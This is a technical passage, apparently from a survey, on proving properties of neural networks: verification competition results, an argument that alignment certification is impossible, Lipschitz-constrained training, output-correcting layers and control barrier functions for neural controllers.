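The search rarely has to split every ReLU unit. Katz and colleagues tested 45 small networks for ACAS Xu, a system that tells unmanned aircraft how to avoid collisions. Each network had 300 ReLU units, but the search typically went only 20 to 70 splits deep. After it had split about 10% of the units, the resulting bounds often fixed the state of all the others.

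### What verifiers could prove in 2026

Verification has become much faster since 2017, when Katz and colleagues needed an average of 2.7 hours per network to prove one ACAS Xu property on 41 of the 45 networks and ran out of time on the other four. In the 2026 verification competition, three tools settled all 186 ACAS Xu questions with a limit of about two minutes each.

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports results for networks that range from about 100 parameters to 138 million. The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines linear bounds with branch-and-bound and runs on graphics processors. It settled 3,164 of the 3,373 questions in the main track, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. The table shows its results on five benchmarks.

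| Task | Parameters | Inputs | What the property covers | Proved | Refuted | Open |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 5 | Ranges of flight conditions | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Safety certificates for controllers | 1,000–4,000 | 2–6 | The whole bounded state space | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Image classifier (VGG-16) | 138 million | 150,528 | Changes to pixels of given images | 18 | 0 | 0 |
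| Image classifiers (CIFAR-100) | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | Small changes to given images | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | Changes of at most 1/255 to given images | 123 | 0 | 77 |

The number of parameters is a poor predictor of how hard a network is to verify. VGG-16 has about 2,000 times as many parameters as the transformers, yet the winning tool proved every VGG-16 property and left more than a third of the transformer questions unresolved. Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 transformer questions, but it also gave ten incorrect answers on other tasks. Size does matter at larger scales, and *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) describes networks with more than a few million neurons as a continuing challenge.

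The scope of the proofs matters at least as much. Each image proof covers only images close to one picture, so it doesn't apply to the next photograph a camera takes. The certificates for controllers cover every state in a bounded region, but those networks have at most six inputs.

Ladner and colleagues also describe classifiers trained so that their stability could be proved. The best one for changes of up to 2/255 per pixel labeled 84% of test images correctly, and for 66% the label was both correct and provably stable. For changes of up to 8/255, the figures were about 57% and 35%. So training for provability currently reduces accuracy, even when the proof only has to show that small changes to a picture don't change its label.

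The verifiers contain errors. The winner gave one incorrect answer, and another leading tool, NeuralSAT, gave 94. Many algorithms also assume exact real numbers, but computers round, so a property that holds by a tiny margin in exact arithmetic may fail when the network runs. Ladner and colleagues would like tools to supply proofs that a separate program can check, but the competition doesn't require this yet.

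### An argument that certification is impossible

Agarwal (2026) argues in *No Certificate for Alignment* that no procedure for certifying AI systems as aligned over an open-ended range of inputs can be sound, complete and tractable at once, although it can have any two of these properties. A sound procedure never certifies a misaligned system, a complete one never rejects an aligned system, and a tractable one runs in time polynomial in the size of the system.

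The argument rests on two theorems. One is that a sound and complete procedure can't be tractable. For ReLU networks, this follows from the NP-hardness result, assuming P ≠ NP. For systems that can simulate any computer program, it follows from Rice's theorem, by which no algorithm can decide for every program whether what it computes has a given non-trivial property.

The other theorem is that a sound and tractable procedure can't be complete. A tractable procedure can try only finitely many inputs. For any such set of inputs, there can be an aligned and a misaligned system that behave identically on all of them. The procedure has to give both systems the same verdict, so it will be wrong about one of them.

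The first theorem is correct, but it is about procedures that must handle every possible network, so it doesn't show that any particular network is hard to verify. Agarwal also acknowledges that Rice's theorem doesn't strictly apply to deployed language models, because they have fixed context windows and finite precision.

The second theorem needs an extra assumption, that the procedure can only run a system, not inspect it, as Agarwal's own example shows. In the example, a system outputs 1 if its input exceeds a threshold θ and 0 otherwise, and it counts as aligned if θ ≤ 0.05. Systems with θ = 0.04 and θ = 0.06 differ only on inputs between those values and give the same results on all other inputs, so tests there can't distinguish them. But by Agarwal's definition the procedure receives the system itself, so it can read θ directly. Similarly, the proof for the two-unit network covered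 infinitely many inputs without testing any.

Contrary to Agarwal's claim, this theorem would not hold if P = NP, at least for ReLU networks and linear properties, because exact verification would then be sound, complete and tractable. An unbounded set of inputs also doesn't make verification impossible by itself. The enumeration method that Froese and colleagues analyse covers all real-valued inputs, because a ReLU network has only finitely many linear regions.

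With the extra assumption, the theorem is a valid limit on black-box testing, the only kind available to an outsider who can query a commercial model but can't see its weights. For the threshold systems, Agarwal proves that a sound tester with n queries can be forced to reject all the aligned systems in an interval of width at least 1/(2(n + 1)). With nine queries, that is at least 5% of the range.

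Agarwal also describes what can still be achieved if one property is given up. Giving up tractability allows exact verifiers to handle moderately sized components with bounded inputs, such as embedded controllers. Giving up completeness over all inputs allows fast methods to certify a bounded region, although ensuring that this region matches real use may be harder than the verification itself. Giving up strict soundness allows testing to limit the probability of certifying a bad system. Agarwal recommends that every safety claim state which property it gives up, what it covers and what it leaves out, which is sensible whether or not one accepts the theorems.

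An experiment by Agarwal illustrates the second option. Agarwal trained a network with two inputs and 32 hidden units to keep its output above 0.5 on a square, then used interval bounds to check it. The bounds certified boxes covering up to 49% of the square but failed on boxes covering 64% or more. This mainly shows that interval bounds get looser on larger boxes, although Agarwal presents it as confirmation of the impossibility result. A network of this size has at most 529 linear regions, so an exact verifier could check them all.

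### Proofs for particular networks

Developers can avoid worst-case hardness because they choose which network to build. In *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024) accept that no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary AI system is aligned, but point out that one can still construct infinitely many provably aligned systems by combining operations that already have proofs. They argue that guarantees should therefore come from the architecture, and that the system should also have to stop after finitely many steps. This approach avoids the limit set by Rice's theorem, but someone still has to find operations that are both provable and useful, and define "aligned" precisely enough for a proof.

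Restricting a network's structure can also make a hard calculation easy. Froese and colleagues show that one version of the Lipschitz constant can be computed in polynomial time if the network's output is a convex function of its inputs. Bounding the inputs helps when the physical system has natural limits, as with the distance, angles and speeds in ACAS Xu. It helps less with a language model, because there are about 10⁴⁷⁰ possible prompts of just 100 tokens and nobody has a formula for a harmful answer.

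AI is also making proofs easier to produce. Stanley Bak and Doug Webbe built Vibecheck by having Claude write the code over two months. It came second in the 2026 competition and gave no incorrect answers. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, expects AI to write proofs for ordinary software too, which would make it practical to verify much more of it. Such proofs can be trustworthy even if the model that writes them often makes mistakes, because a small, verified checker rejects any invalid proof.

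A checker can't determine whether a property is the right one to require. Katz and colleagues tested a property requiring that "clear of conflict" never be the worst-scoring advice when another aircraft is distant and much slower. The property failed on 35 networks, but the researchers later concluded that the networks' behaviour was acceptable.

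## Can limits be built into the weights or the output layer?

Developers can build a limit into a network so that it holds for every input, instead of verifying the network after training. One way is to keep the weights in a region where a matrix calculation proves that the network can't react too strongly to changes in its input. Another is to add a final layer that moves every raw output into an allowed set. Both guarantees hold even if training ends at a poor optimum. But the first method limits only the network's sensitivity, and the second enforces only rules that someone can write down as a set of allowed outputs.

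### A matrix condition that limits sensitivity

*Neural network training under semidefinite constraints* (Pauli, Funcke and colleagues, 2022) puts an upper limit L on a network's Lipschitz constant. To enforce this limit, the method builds a matrix M from the weights and requires it to be positive definite, meaning vᵀMv > 0 for every non-zero vector v.

The smallest case is a network with one hidden unit, f(z) = w₁φ(w₀z), where the slope of φ always lies between 0 and 1, as it does for ReLU and tanh. If two inputs differ by Δz, the unit's input differs by w₀Δz. Its output differs by some Δh, which can't have the opposite sign or be larger in size, so

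Δh(w₀Δz − Δh) ≥ 0.

The matrix M has the rows (L², −w₀p, 0), (−w₀p, 2p, −w₁) and (0, −w₁, 1), where p is an auxiliary positive number. For v = (Δz, Δh, w₁Δh), positive definiteness gives

L²Δz² − 2pΔh(w₀Δz − Δh) − (w₁Δh)² ≥ 0.

The middle term only subtracts, so (w₁Δh)² is at most L²Δz². Since w₁Δh is the change in the network's output, the output changes by at most L times the change in the input for every pair of inputs. The proof doesn't use any data. In a larger network, weight matrices replace w₀ and w₁, and each hidden unit has its own p.

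### Training with a log-determinant barrier

Pauli and colleagues add −μ log det M to the loss to keep M positive definite. The determinant is the product of the eigenvalues, which are all positive inside the feasible set. The smallest eigenvalue reaches zero at the boundary, so the determinant does too. With w₁ = 3, L = 10 and p = 9, the determinant of the small matrix is 900 − 81w₀², which reaches zero at w₀ = 10/3. There w₀w₁ = 10, so the network's sensitivity equals the limit. The barrier's force on w₀ rises from 0.56μ at w₀ = 2 to about 30μ at w₀ = 3.3.

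As with simple bounds on the weights, the constraint's value is exact no matter how small the data batches are, and a strictly feasible starting point is easy to find because a network with small enough weights meets any positive limit.

After each update, the program tries to compute a Cholesky factorisation of M, which writes M as a triangular matrix times its own transpose. This succeeds only if M is positive definite. A positive determinant isn't enough, because a matrix with two negative eigenvalues can also have one. The check adds no extra computation, since the gradient calculation needs the same factorisation. Pauli and colleagues keep the steps small and shrink them over time instead of using a line search, so they have no proof that every step stays feasible. But one successful factorisation at the end proves that the final network satisfies the limit.

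The gradient of log det M is the inverse of M, which would be slow to compute for a deep network. But each layer interacts only with its neighbours, so the non-zero blocks of M lie on or next to the diagonal. The program can therefore factorise one small block per layer, and it needs only the matching blocks of the inverse. For ten hidden layers of 100 units, this takes very roughly a hundredth of the work of treating M as a full matrix.

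Fixing the auxiliary numbers in advance makes M linear in the weights, so the feasible set is convex. Dvurechensky and Staudigl's methods can then keep every iterate feasible, but Pauli and colleagues used Adam instead. Training the auxiliary numbers as well allows more networks but makes the feasible set non-convex.

The table shows results for a toy problem with two inputs and three classes, where the limit was 50, and for small images of handwritten digits, where it was 20. The barrier rows are for the version that also trains the auxiliary numbers. ADMM is an earlier method that repeatedly solves a semidefinite program, an optimisation problem with a matrix constraint of this kind. The bounds are averages over differently initialised networks, and the training times are multiples of the time without a limit.

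| Task | Method | Proven bound | Test accuracy | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toy problem | No limit | 10,780 | 86.8% | 1 |
| Toy problem | Barrier | 43.9 | 90.3% | 1.15 |
| Toy problem | Projection after each step | 48.3 | 90.2% | 7.35 |
| Toy problem | ADMM | 46.1 | 85.1% | 78.7 |
| Digits | No limit | 597 | 97.8% | 1 |
| Digits | Barrier | 16.7 | 98.2% | 1.74 |

The barrier kept the networks within the limit while adding little training time, and accuracy rose slightly. On the digits, ADMM took 104 times as long as unconstrained training and reached 88.3% accuracy. Its networks had a much tighter bound of 7.8, though, so the accuracies aren't comparable.

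Pauli and colleagues also trained a Wasserstein generative adversarial network, in which one network produces images and another, the discriminator, scores how real they look. The theory requires the discriminator's Lipschitz constant to be at most 1. Weight clipping, a common way to enforce this, gave an average bound on the constant of 0.005, far stricter than necessary. A gradient penalty gave 1,234, and the barrier gave 1.38 but took 2.4 times as long as clipping.

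A bound of 1.38 doesn't confirm that the constant is at most 1. Pauli and colleagues explain that computing the tightest bound for this network was intractable, so they used a cruder calculation that overestimates the constant. If M stayed positive definite during training, its final value would prove that the constant is at most 1, but the published table doesn't include that check.

### What a Lipschitz bound proves about a classifier

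Suppose a classifier's outputs have a Lipschitz bound of 10, and on some image the winning class leads the runner-up by 2. If the input changes by a distance r, the vector of outputs moves by at most 10r. The difference between two outputs then changes by at most √2 · 10r, with the worst case when one rises and the other falls equally. The winner can lose its lead only if

√2 · 10r ≥ 2, or r ≥ 0.14.

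No smaller change to the input can alter the class, whether from noise or an adversary. For an image of 14 × 14 pixels with values between 0 and 1, a distance of 0.14 means changing every pixel by 0.01, or one pixel by 0.14.

The result depends on the ratio of the lead to the bound. Dividing all the outputs by ten would reduce the bound to 1 and the lead to 0.2, so r would stay the same. Pauli and colleagues report bounds and accuracies but not leads, so their results don't show how large a change each network tolerates. The bound also doesn't show that the label is correct, because a wrong label with the same lead would be just as stable.

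### Looseness and scale

*A Scalable Approach for Safe and Robust Learning via Lipschitz-Constrained Networks* describes the common shortcut of multiplying the norms of the weight matrices.

 For the earlier network ReLU(z) − ReLU(z − 1), each layer has a norm of √2, so the product is 2, although the true Lipschitz constant is 1. The matrix condition accounts for the way the two units cancel each other, and it can prove any bound above 1. (With both auxiliary numbers equal to p > 1, it holds whenever L² > p.)

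Even an exact Lipschitz constant can describe a network poorly, because it reflects only the steepest point. The earlier network with a spike between two training inputs has a constant of 200, although its output is flat everywhere else. *ECLipsE-Gen-Local* (Xu, 2025) computes tighter bounds that apply only to a chosen region of inputs and are still strict upper bounds there.

The matrix also grows with the total number of hidden units. *Scalable Incremental Robustness Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Systems* (Wang, Seiler and colleagues, 2026) describes several ways to reduce the computing resources needed for a trained network. ECLipsE solves one small semidefinite program per layer, so its memory use doesn't grow with depth, and its bounds are nearly as tight as those from the full matrix. ECLipsE-Fast replaces those programs with a formula, which is much faster but gives looser bounds.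 EP-LipSDP turns the problem into an eigenvalue problem that gradient methods can solve, and it keeps the best bound the full matrix can give.

Training under such a constraint is harder to scale than checking a finished network, because training has to repeat the check at every update. *A Scalable Approach for Safe and Robust Learning via Lipschitz-Constrained Networks* (2025) notes that semidefinite training methods have worked on small networks but are hard to scale to larger ones. An alternative is an architecture whose weights satisfy the bound automatically, but it has to be designed carefully.

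### Correcting the output

A limit on sensitivity can't express a rule such as "never request more power than the battery holds". For rules about outputs, developers can leave the weights free and add a layer that corrects the network's raw output y. If the rule for input z is a(z) · y ≤ b(z), the nearest allowed output is

y − a · ReLU(a · y − b) / ‖a‖².

The correction is zero when the rule already holds. *HardNet* (Min and Azizan, 2024) gives an example with two outputs and the rule y₁ ≥ z·y₂, so a = (−1, z) and b = 0. Suppose z = 1 and the raw output is (3, 5). Then a · y = 2 and ‖a‖² = 2, so the layer subtracts 1 · (−1, 1) and returns (4, 4), which just satisfies the rule. If z = 2 instead, a · y = 7 and ‖a‖² = 5, so the layer subtracts 1.4 · (−1, 2) and returns (4.4, 2.2).

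With several rules, finding the nearest allowed output generally requires solving an optimisation problem for every input. HardNet avoids this with a formula that gives an allowed output, though not always the nearest one. For rules of the form l ≤ Ay ≤ u, where A, l and u may all depend on z, it returns

y + A⁺[ReLU(l − Ay) − ReLU(Ay − u)], with A⁺ = Aᵀ(AAᵀ)⁻¹.

Since AA⁺ is the identity, each violated rule ends up exactly at its limit, and the values of the other rules don't change. For example, under the rules y₁ ≤ 1 and y₁ + y₂ ≤ 1, a raw output of (2, −1.5) breaks only the first. The nearest allowed output is (1, −1.5), but HardNet returns (1, −0.5) because it keeps y₁ + y₂ at 0.5.

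The formula requires the rows of A to be linearly independent, so there can't be more two-sided rules than outputs. For other convex sets, Min and Azizan suggest putting an optimisation solver inside the layer, which is slower.

### What the correction costs

Min and Azizan prove that the layer doesn't reduce what a network can represent. If plain networks can approximate every function in some class, then networks with the layer can approximate every function in that class that obeys the rules. The reason is that the correction can magnify an approximation error by at most a factor of

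1 + 2‖A⁺‖‖A‖,

which is about 6.2 for the two rules above. A plain network that is accurate enough therefore remains accurate after correction. The theorem assumes a bounded, closed set of inputs on which A varies continuously. It shows that good weights exist, but not that training finds them.

In one experiment, Min and Azizan trained networks on 50 points to learn a function on the interval from −2 to 2 that had to avoid certain regions. The points came first from only the middle of the interval and then from all of it. DC3, one of the competing methods, corrects outputs with a series of gradient steps. The table shows averages over five runs.

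| Method | Error, middle only | Largest violation | Error, whole interval | Largest violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 1.85 | 3.16 | 0.04 | 0.73 |
| Penalty | 2.36 | 3.70 | 0.05 | 0.69 |
| DC3 | 1.15 | 2.31 | 0.04 | 0.48 |
| HardNet | 0.16 | 0 | 0.06 | 0 |

HardNet was much more accurate than the other methods only where training data was missing, because the rules contained information about the function there. When the training data covered the whole interval, HardNet was slightly less accurate than the others but still the only method that didn't violate the rules.

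In another experiment, networks learned to solve non-convex optimisation problems with 100 variables, 50 equality constraints and 50 inequality constraints. The solver IPOPT reached an average objective of −14.28 (lower is better) in 1,182 milliseconds. HardNet reached −14.10 in 6.7 milliseconds, with no violations. DC3 also met the constraints but reached only −12.57. A network trained with penalties reached −13.13 and slightly violated all 50 equality constraints.

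Min and Azizan also trained a controller to steer a simulated vehicle around two obstacles, using rules derived from control barrier functions. HardNet broke none of the rules and had an objective value of 519, where lower is better. A standard method that minimally corrects an existing controller's actions was also safe but had a value of 948, because it can't plan a better route. The penalty method had a value of 480 but broke the rules.

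However, the layer can interfere with training. Suppose a network has one output, the rule is y ≤ 1, the target is 0.5 and the raw output is 3. The layer returns 1, and it would still return 1 if the raw output fell to 2.9. The gradient is therefore zero, and this example can't move the weights towards the target. With more outputs, the layer removes only the part of the gradient that points across the violated limits, though that part may be the whole gradient.

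Min and Azizan produced this failure by training a network on a single example with a learning rate of 0.01. Either adding a second example or raising the learning rate to 0.1 got training moving again. They consider the problem rare when training uses batches. They suggest training first without the layer, using a penalty on violations, so that most raw outputs are already allowed when the layer is switched on.

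### An interior-point map for predictive control

Tabas and Zhang (2022), in *Safe and Efficient Model Predictive Control Using Neural Networks*, avoid projection by starting from a point inside the allowed set. Model predictive control plans a short sequence of actions by solving an optimisation problem, carries out the first action, then plans again. The solver may be too slow for some systems, so Tabas and Zhang train a network to replace it.

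Their phase I finds a strictly feasible plan for every state. In their test system, they do this with a simple linear formula computed once in advance. The network then produces a raw output inside a cube, and a function called the gauge map stretches the cube to fit the allowed set around the feasible plan. An output halfway from the centre of the cube to its surface becomes a plan halfway from the feasible plan to the boundary of the allowed set, in the same direction. For example, if the allowed actions run from 2 to 6 and the feasible action is 3, a raw output of 0.5 becomes 4.5 and −0.5 becomes 2.5.

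The method uses phase I and the search through the interior from interior-point methods, but it omits the barrier term, which is unnecessary because every possible set of weights gives an allowed plan. The gauge map is also one-to-one, so different raw outputs never map to the same boundary point, as they can under projection.

Tabas and Zhang tested the method on a system with three state variables, two control inputs and plans of five steps. Over 100 trials, the average cost of its plans was 0.7% above the optimum, compared with 1.0% for a network with a projection layer. The method took 1.5 milliseconds per plan, and the projection network took 24. It requires linear dynamics, linear constraints and disturbances within known limits.

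### Allowed sets with gaps

Many safety rules allow regions separated by a gap, such as passing an obstacle on the left or on the right. *ShardNet* (Chung and Kousik, 2026) handles allowed sets made up of several polyhedra (regions with flat sides). A second network estimates the distance from the raw output to each polyhedron, and the layer projects the output onto the one estimated to be nearest.

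Suppose an output y is allowed if y ≤ −1 or y ≥ 1, and the raw output is 0.3. The nearest allowed output is 1. If the second network wrongly picks y ≤ −1, the layer returns −1, which is worse but still allowed. The guarantee therefore doesn't depend on how well either network is trained. The layer also excludes any polyhedron that is empty for the current input, so it always returns an allowed output if one exists.

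Chung and Kousik tested ShardNet on a double integrator, a point mass whose controller sets its acceleration. The controller had to imitate a given policy while keeping the mass's position and velocity inside a safe set, the union of two polyhedra. A network trained in the ordinary way imitated the policy almost perfectly, with a loss of 0.000008, but often let the mass leave the safe set. Repairing that network afterwards made it safe but raised the loss to 0.8. ShardNet was safe throughout training and reached a loss of 0.3.

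In a harder test, a learned network defined a safe set made up of thousands of polyhedra. When Chung and Kousik had verified the network, none of the 3,000 simulated runs violated a constraint. Without verification, 0.67% of runs violated the safety constraints, and in 0.17% the controller reached a state with no allowed action. All the experiments used low-dimensional systems, and solving the projection problem slows the controller down.

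### What an output rule leaves open

An output layer needs to know the allowed set, and if that set is learned, the guarantee again applies only to the learned model. *Learning Safety-Compatible Observers for Unknown Systems* (Bae, Roh and Choi, 2025) uses HardNet's formula in a network that estimates a system's hidden state from measurements. The layer enforces a condition that makes estimation errors shrink, but the condition is based on a learned model of the system's dynamics. Extending the guarantee to the real system requires further assumptions about how accurate that model is, and the error may shrink only to a small value instead of zero.

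The allowed set must also contain at least one output for every input, and a rule that seems harmless can leave none. Suppose a car is travelling at 20 metres per second, 20 metres from a wall, and can brake at no more than 8 metres per second squared. It needs 25 metres to stop. A layer that keeps braking between zero and the maximum will enforce that limit correctly, but the car will still hit the wall. A stricter rule, "don't hit the wall in the next tenth of a second", also allows the car to continue at first, and by the time it forbids any action, no available action can satisfy it.

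To prevent this, Tabas and Zhang require a set of states from which some allowed action always keeps the system inside the set, whatever the disturbance. ShardNet's controllers need a similar set, but one defined without disturbances. Chung and Kousik acknowledge that the difficulty of finding such a set limits these controllers to simple systems in practice.

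## Can a control barrier function certify a neural controller?

A control barrier function h(s) is a formula that takes the state s of a physical system, such as a car's position and speed. It defines a set of states that a controller can always keep the system inside, and a limit on each action is derived from it. This limit restricts the controller while the system runs, whereas a log barrier, despite the similar name, acts on a network's weights x only during training.

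The guarantee covers every moment of every run that starts in the safe set, and a correction step can make it hold whatever the controller's weights are. But it requires an accurate model of the system and a valid h. When h is a neural network, proofs of validity have mostly covered systems with no more than about eight state variables.

### A speed limit that shrinks to zero at the edge

The safe set consists of the states with h(s) ≥ 0. The usual model of the system is

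ds/dt = F(s) + G(s)u,

where u is the controller's action, which has to stay within fixed limits. The function h is a control barrier function if the safe set contains no forbidden states and if, at every state in the set, some allowed action gives

dh/dt ≥ −αh(s),

with a fixed rate α > 0. (The general definition replaces αh with any increasing function of h that is zero at zero.) So h may fall, but the permitted speed of the fall shrinks to zero at the edge. C3PO's rule that an update may use 5% of the slack has the same shape.

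The proof that the state never leaves takes one line. The derivative of e^(αt)h is e^(αt)(dh/dt + αh), which is never negative, so

h(t) ≥ h(0) · e^(−αt).

If h is positive at the start, it stays positive forever. (A start exactly on the edge needs extra conditions, for instance that the gradient of h isn't zero there.)

Suppose a vehicle must stay at least 1 metre from a wall, and its controller sets the speed directly. Let d be its distance from the wall in metres, h = d − 1 and α = 1. The condition then limits the vehicle's approach speed to d − 1 metres per second, which is 2 metres per second at a distance of 3 metres and 0.1 at 1.1 metres. If the vehicle starts 3 metres away and always approaches at the limit, it is 1.74 metres from the wall after one second and 1.01 metres after five, and it never reaches 1 metre.

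Unlike a log barrier, h is still defined after a violation. At 0.5 metres from the wall, h is −0.5, and the same formula requires the vehicle to back away at 0.5 metres per second or more.

A real car's controller sets the acceleration, and then h = d − 1 no longer works. A car that is 3 metres from the wall and moving at 20 metres per second can't slow down to 2 metres per second at once. For a car that can brake at up to 8 metres per second squared, a valid choice subtracts the braking distance:

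h = d − 1 − v²/16, for a speed v towards the wall.

Under full braking, the distance to the wall and the braking distance shrink at the same rate, so h stays constant and the condition holds. For a car travelling at 20 metres per second, h is zero 26 metres from the wall, where the car must brake fully. At 36 metres, the condition requires braking at 4 metres per second squared or harder, and at 46 metres, it allows the car to keep its speed. The car in the earlier example, 20 metres from the wall at 20 metres per second, has h = −6, so the guarantee never applied to it.

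### Correcting a neural policy's action

Written out for the model above, the condition on the action is

∇h · F(s) + (∇h · G(s))u + αh(s) ≥ 0.

At any given state, everything here except u is a known number, so the condition is linear in u. A small program can therefore take the action that the neural policy proposes and find the nearest safe one:

minimise ‖u − u_policy‖² subject to the condition and the limits on u.

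This is a quadratic programme, a convex problem that a solver can handle at every control step. If the policy proposes accelerating at 1 metre per second squared when the car is 36 metres from the wall, the programme changes this to braking at 4 metres per second squared. At 60 metres, it leaves the proposal unchanged. With one rule and no limits on u, the solution is the same projection formula that hard output layers use.

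The proof doesn't depend on the policy's weights, so it covers every policy tried during training and doesn't require the thousands of runs per update that LB-SGD needs. It applies only to the policy and the correction together, so a policy trained with the correction may be unsafe without it.

Wang's 2023 master's thesis, *Synthesis and Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, tested this on a simulated point robot that had to reach a goal without hitting an obstacle. The state had two position variables and two velocity variables, and Wang trained the policy with PPO. Several training runs ended in collisions without the correction, and none did with it. The corrected policy also earned more reward at first, because it didn't waste time on crashes. But it improved more slowly and ended with a lower reward, because the learned safe set excluded some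 safe states.

The proof assumes that the correction acts continuously, but a computer updates the action at intervals. In the first wall example, a vehicle that holds its speed at the limit αh for T seconds changes h to h(1 − αT). With α = 1 and T = 0.1, it keeps 90% of its margin, but with α = 20 and the same T, a vehicle that starts 3 metres from the wall at 40 metres per second reaches the wall before the next update. A stricter condition can allow for the delay, but it requires a bound on how fast the condition's terms change. Wang considers that bound too demanding to compute in real time and suggests using a worst-case value instead.

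### Learning the barrier function

Engineers can write down h for a car and a wall, but there is no general way to find it for complicated systems. One established method, sum-of-squares programming, generally works only when the dynamics and h are polynomials. Another computes the largest safe set on a grid of states, which is practical only up to about five state variables. Researchers therefore train neural networks to serve as h.

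Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation*, train h on sampled states using the sum of three losses. The first is large where h is low at a permitted state, the second where h is high at a forbidden state, and the third where even the best action lets h fall too fast. All three are smooth penalties, not barriers. Training starts with the first two and gradually adds the third. The forbidden states with the highest h get extra weight because h is most wrong there.

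Wang uses a different loss to make the safe set as large as possible. It pushes h towards a solution of

min{ρ(s) − h(s), max over u of (dh/dt + αh(s))} = 0,

where ρ(s) is the distance from s to the nearest forbidden state. At every state, either h equals this distance or the best action only just meets the condition. A lower h would be needlessly cautious.

A training loss of zero does not guarantee that the barrier condition holds at states between the samples. In one of Wang's tests, a network trained on 100,000 states of an inverted pendulum violated the condition at some states in a denser test set. An earlier learning method used a million training states, and its result violated the condition at about 13 of a million test states. The system may leave the safe set through even a small region of violations.

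Wang therefore ran a verifier after every 20 training epochs. It divided the state space into boxes, split those it couldn't settle, and added the centres of the smallest unresolved boxes to the training data. The pendulum network, with 36 hidden neurons, passed verification after 240 epochs and about 20 minutes in total. In a comparison of nine networks, those with ten layers or only four neurons per layer never passed.

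### What a verifier has to check

A proof that h is valid has to establish two facts about the whole region of states:

- h is negative at every forbidden state.
- Wherever h is zero or positive, some allowed action satisfies the condition on dh/dt.

A function h that is negative everywhere passes both checks but has an empty safe set, so the size of the set matters as much as the proof.

The first check concerns only the network's output, so ordinary verifiers can do it. The second is harder because it involves the product of the network's gradient and the system's dynamics. Choosing the action adds little work, because the condition is linear in u. If each component of u has its own limits, the best action sets each component to one of its limits.

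Vertovec and colleagues extend linear bound propagation from the network's output to its gradient, and replace the dynamics with straight-line approximations that have proven error bounds. To handle the products, they use a simple inequality. If p ≥ p₀ and q ≥ q₀, then (p − p₀)(q − q₀) ≥ 0, so

pq ≥ p₀q + q₀p − p₀q₀,

and the right-hand side is linear in p and q. If the resulting bounds can't settle a region, the program splits it along its longest edge and tries again.

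They tested six systems: four with two state variables, one with three and one with four. Each row of the table compares their times on one system with those of dReal, a general solver for nonlinear arithmetic that earlier work used for this purpose.

| Neurons in each hidden layer | Regions examined | Time | dReal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64, 64 | 1,432 | 1.7 s | 635 s |
| 64, 64 | 3,554 | 5.8 s | 1,820 s |
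| 64, 64 | 25,446 | 25 s | Timed out |
| 128, 256, 128 | 9,142 | 145 s | Timed out |
| 64, 64, 8 | 4,608 | 5.9 s | No comparison |
| 64, 64 | 3,026,098 | 2,147 s | No comparison |

All six proofs succeeded on a graphics card with only 6 gigabytes of memory. Where both methods finished, the new one was more than 300 times faster. Proof times for four networks of the same size differed by a factor of more than a thousand, so the system being controlled can affect proof time much more than the size of the network does.

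These proofs show that a safe action exists at every state in the set, but not that a particular neural policy chooses it. To certify the policy, engineers can either add the run-time correction or substitute the policy's action into the condition and verify the two networks together.

### Proofs get expensive with more state variables

In *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks*, Wei, Krishnamurthy and Khorrami (2026) verify the controller directly. They train it together with a Lyapunov function V, which must decrease over time everywhere except very close to a target state. If V decreases on the edge of the region V ≤ c, the system can't leave that region, so h = c − V serves as the barrier function.

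Their verifier also uses branch-and-bound, and it speeds up the search with bounds on the network's second and third derivatives. With only a Lipschitz constant, the worst-case number of boxes grows as (1/δ)ⁿ, where n is the number of state variables and δ is the precision. A bound on second derivatives lowers the exponent to n/2. At n = 8 and δ = 0.01, that reduces the number of boxes from 10¹⁶ to 10⁸, ignoring constants.

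Even so, the time rises steeply with the number of state variables. On a fast graphics card, checking that V decreases took 0.7 seconds for a pendulum with two state variables, 13 seconds for a pole balanced on a cart (four), 506 seconds for a drone moving in a vertical plane (six) and 9.5 hours for a robot arm (eight). The systems also differ in other ways, so these times don't isolate the effect of dimension. But if each further pair of variables multiplied the time by 50, a drone moving in three dimensions, with 12 state variables, would take almost three years. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that the computation needed for branch-and-bound grows rapidly with the number of state variables and may make verification intractable. Wang likewise found that time and memory grow almost exponentially.

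The certified regions can also be small. The proof for the planar drone covers only states within 40 centimetres of its hovering point horizontally and 30 centimetres vertically, and wind that accelerates the drone by at most 0.003 metres per second squared. The certified set filled 72% of the region that Wei and colleagues considered for the pendulum, but only 5% for the pole on the cart.

### Monotone systems

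Some systems, such as monotone ones, have a structure that avoids this growth. In a monotone system, increasing any state variable or input never makes a later state variable smaller. Traffic can work this way, since more cars on one stretch of road now never mean fewer cars later.

*Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity* (Alavi, Zamani and Jafarpour, 2026) trains a network B that is also monotone. Its sign convention is the opposite of the one for h, so low values of B are safe. B must be low at all starting states and above a threshold δ at all unsafe states. Time is discrete, and if B is at most δ at one step, it must be at most δ at the next.

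To check the last condition, they divide the states into boxes and test only the lowest and highest corners of each. A box passes if B ≤ δ at the lowest corner implies B ≤ δ at the successor of the highest corner, meaning the state that follows it. This covers every state s in the box. If B(s) ≤ δ, then B is also at most δ at the lowest corner, because that corner is no larger than s. B is then at most δ at the successor of the highest corner, and therefore also at the successor of s, which is no larger.

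For example, suppose half the cars on a road leave each minute and ten new ones arrive, so s cars become s/2 + 10. The road has room for 50 cars, starts with at most five, and is unsafe with 40 or more. Take B(s) = s and δ = 30. In the box from 0 to 40, B is 0 at the lowest corner, so the box needs checking. It passes because the highest corner leads to 30 cars, which does not exceed δ. In the box from 40 to 50, B is above 30 everywhere, so there is nothing to check. Checking these two boxes is enough to prove that the road never becomes unsafe.

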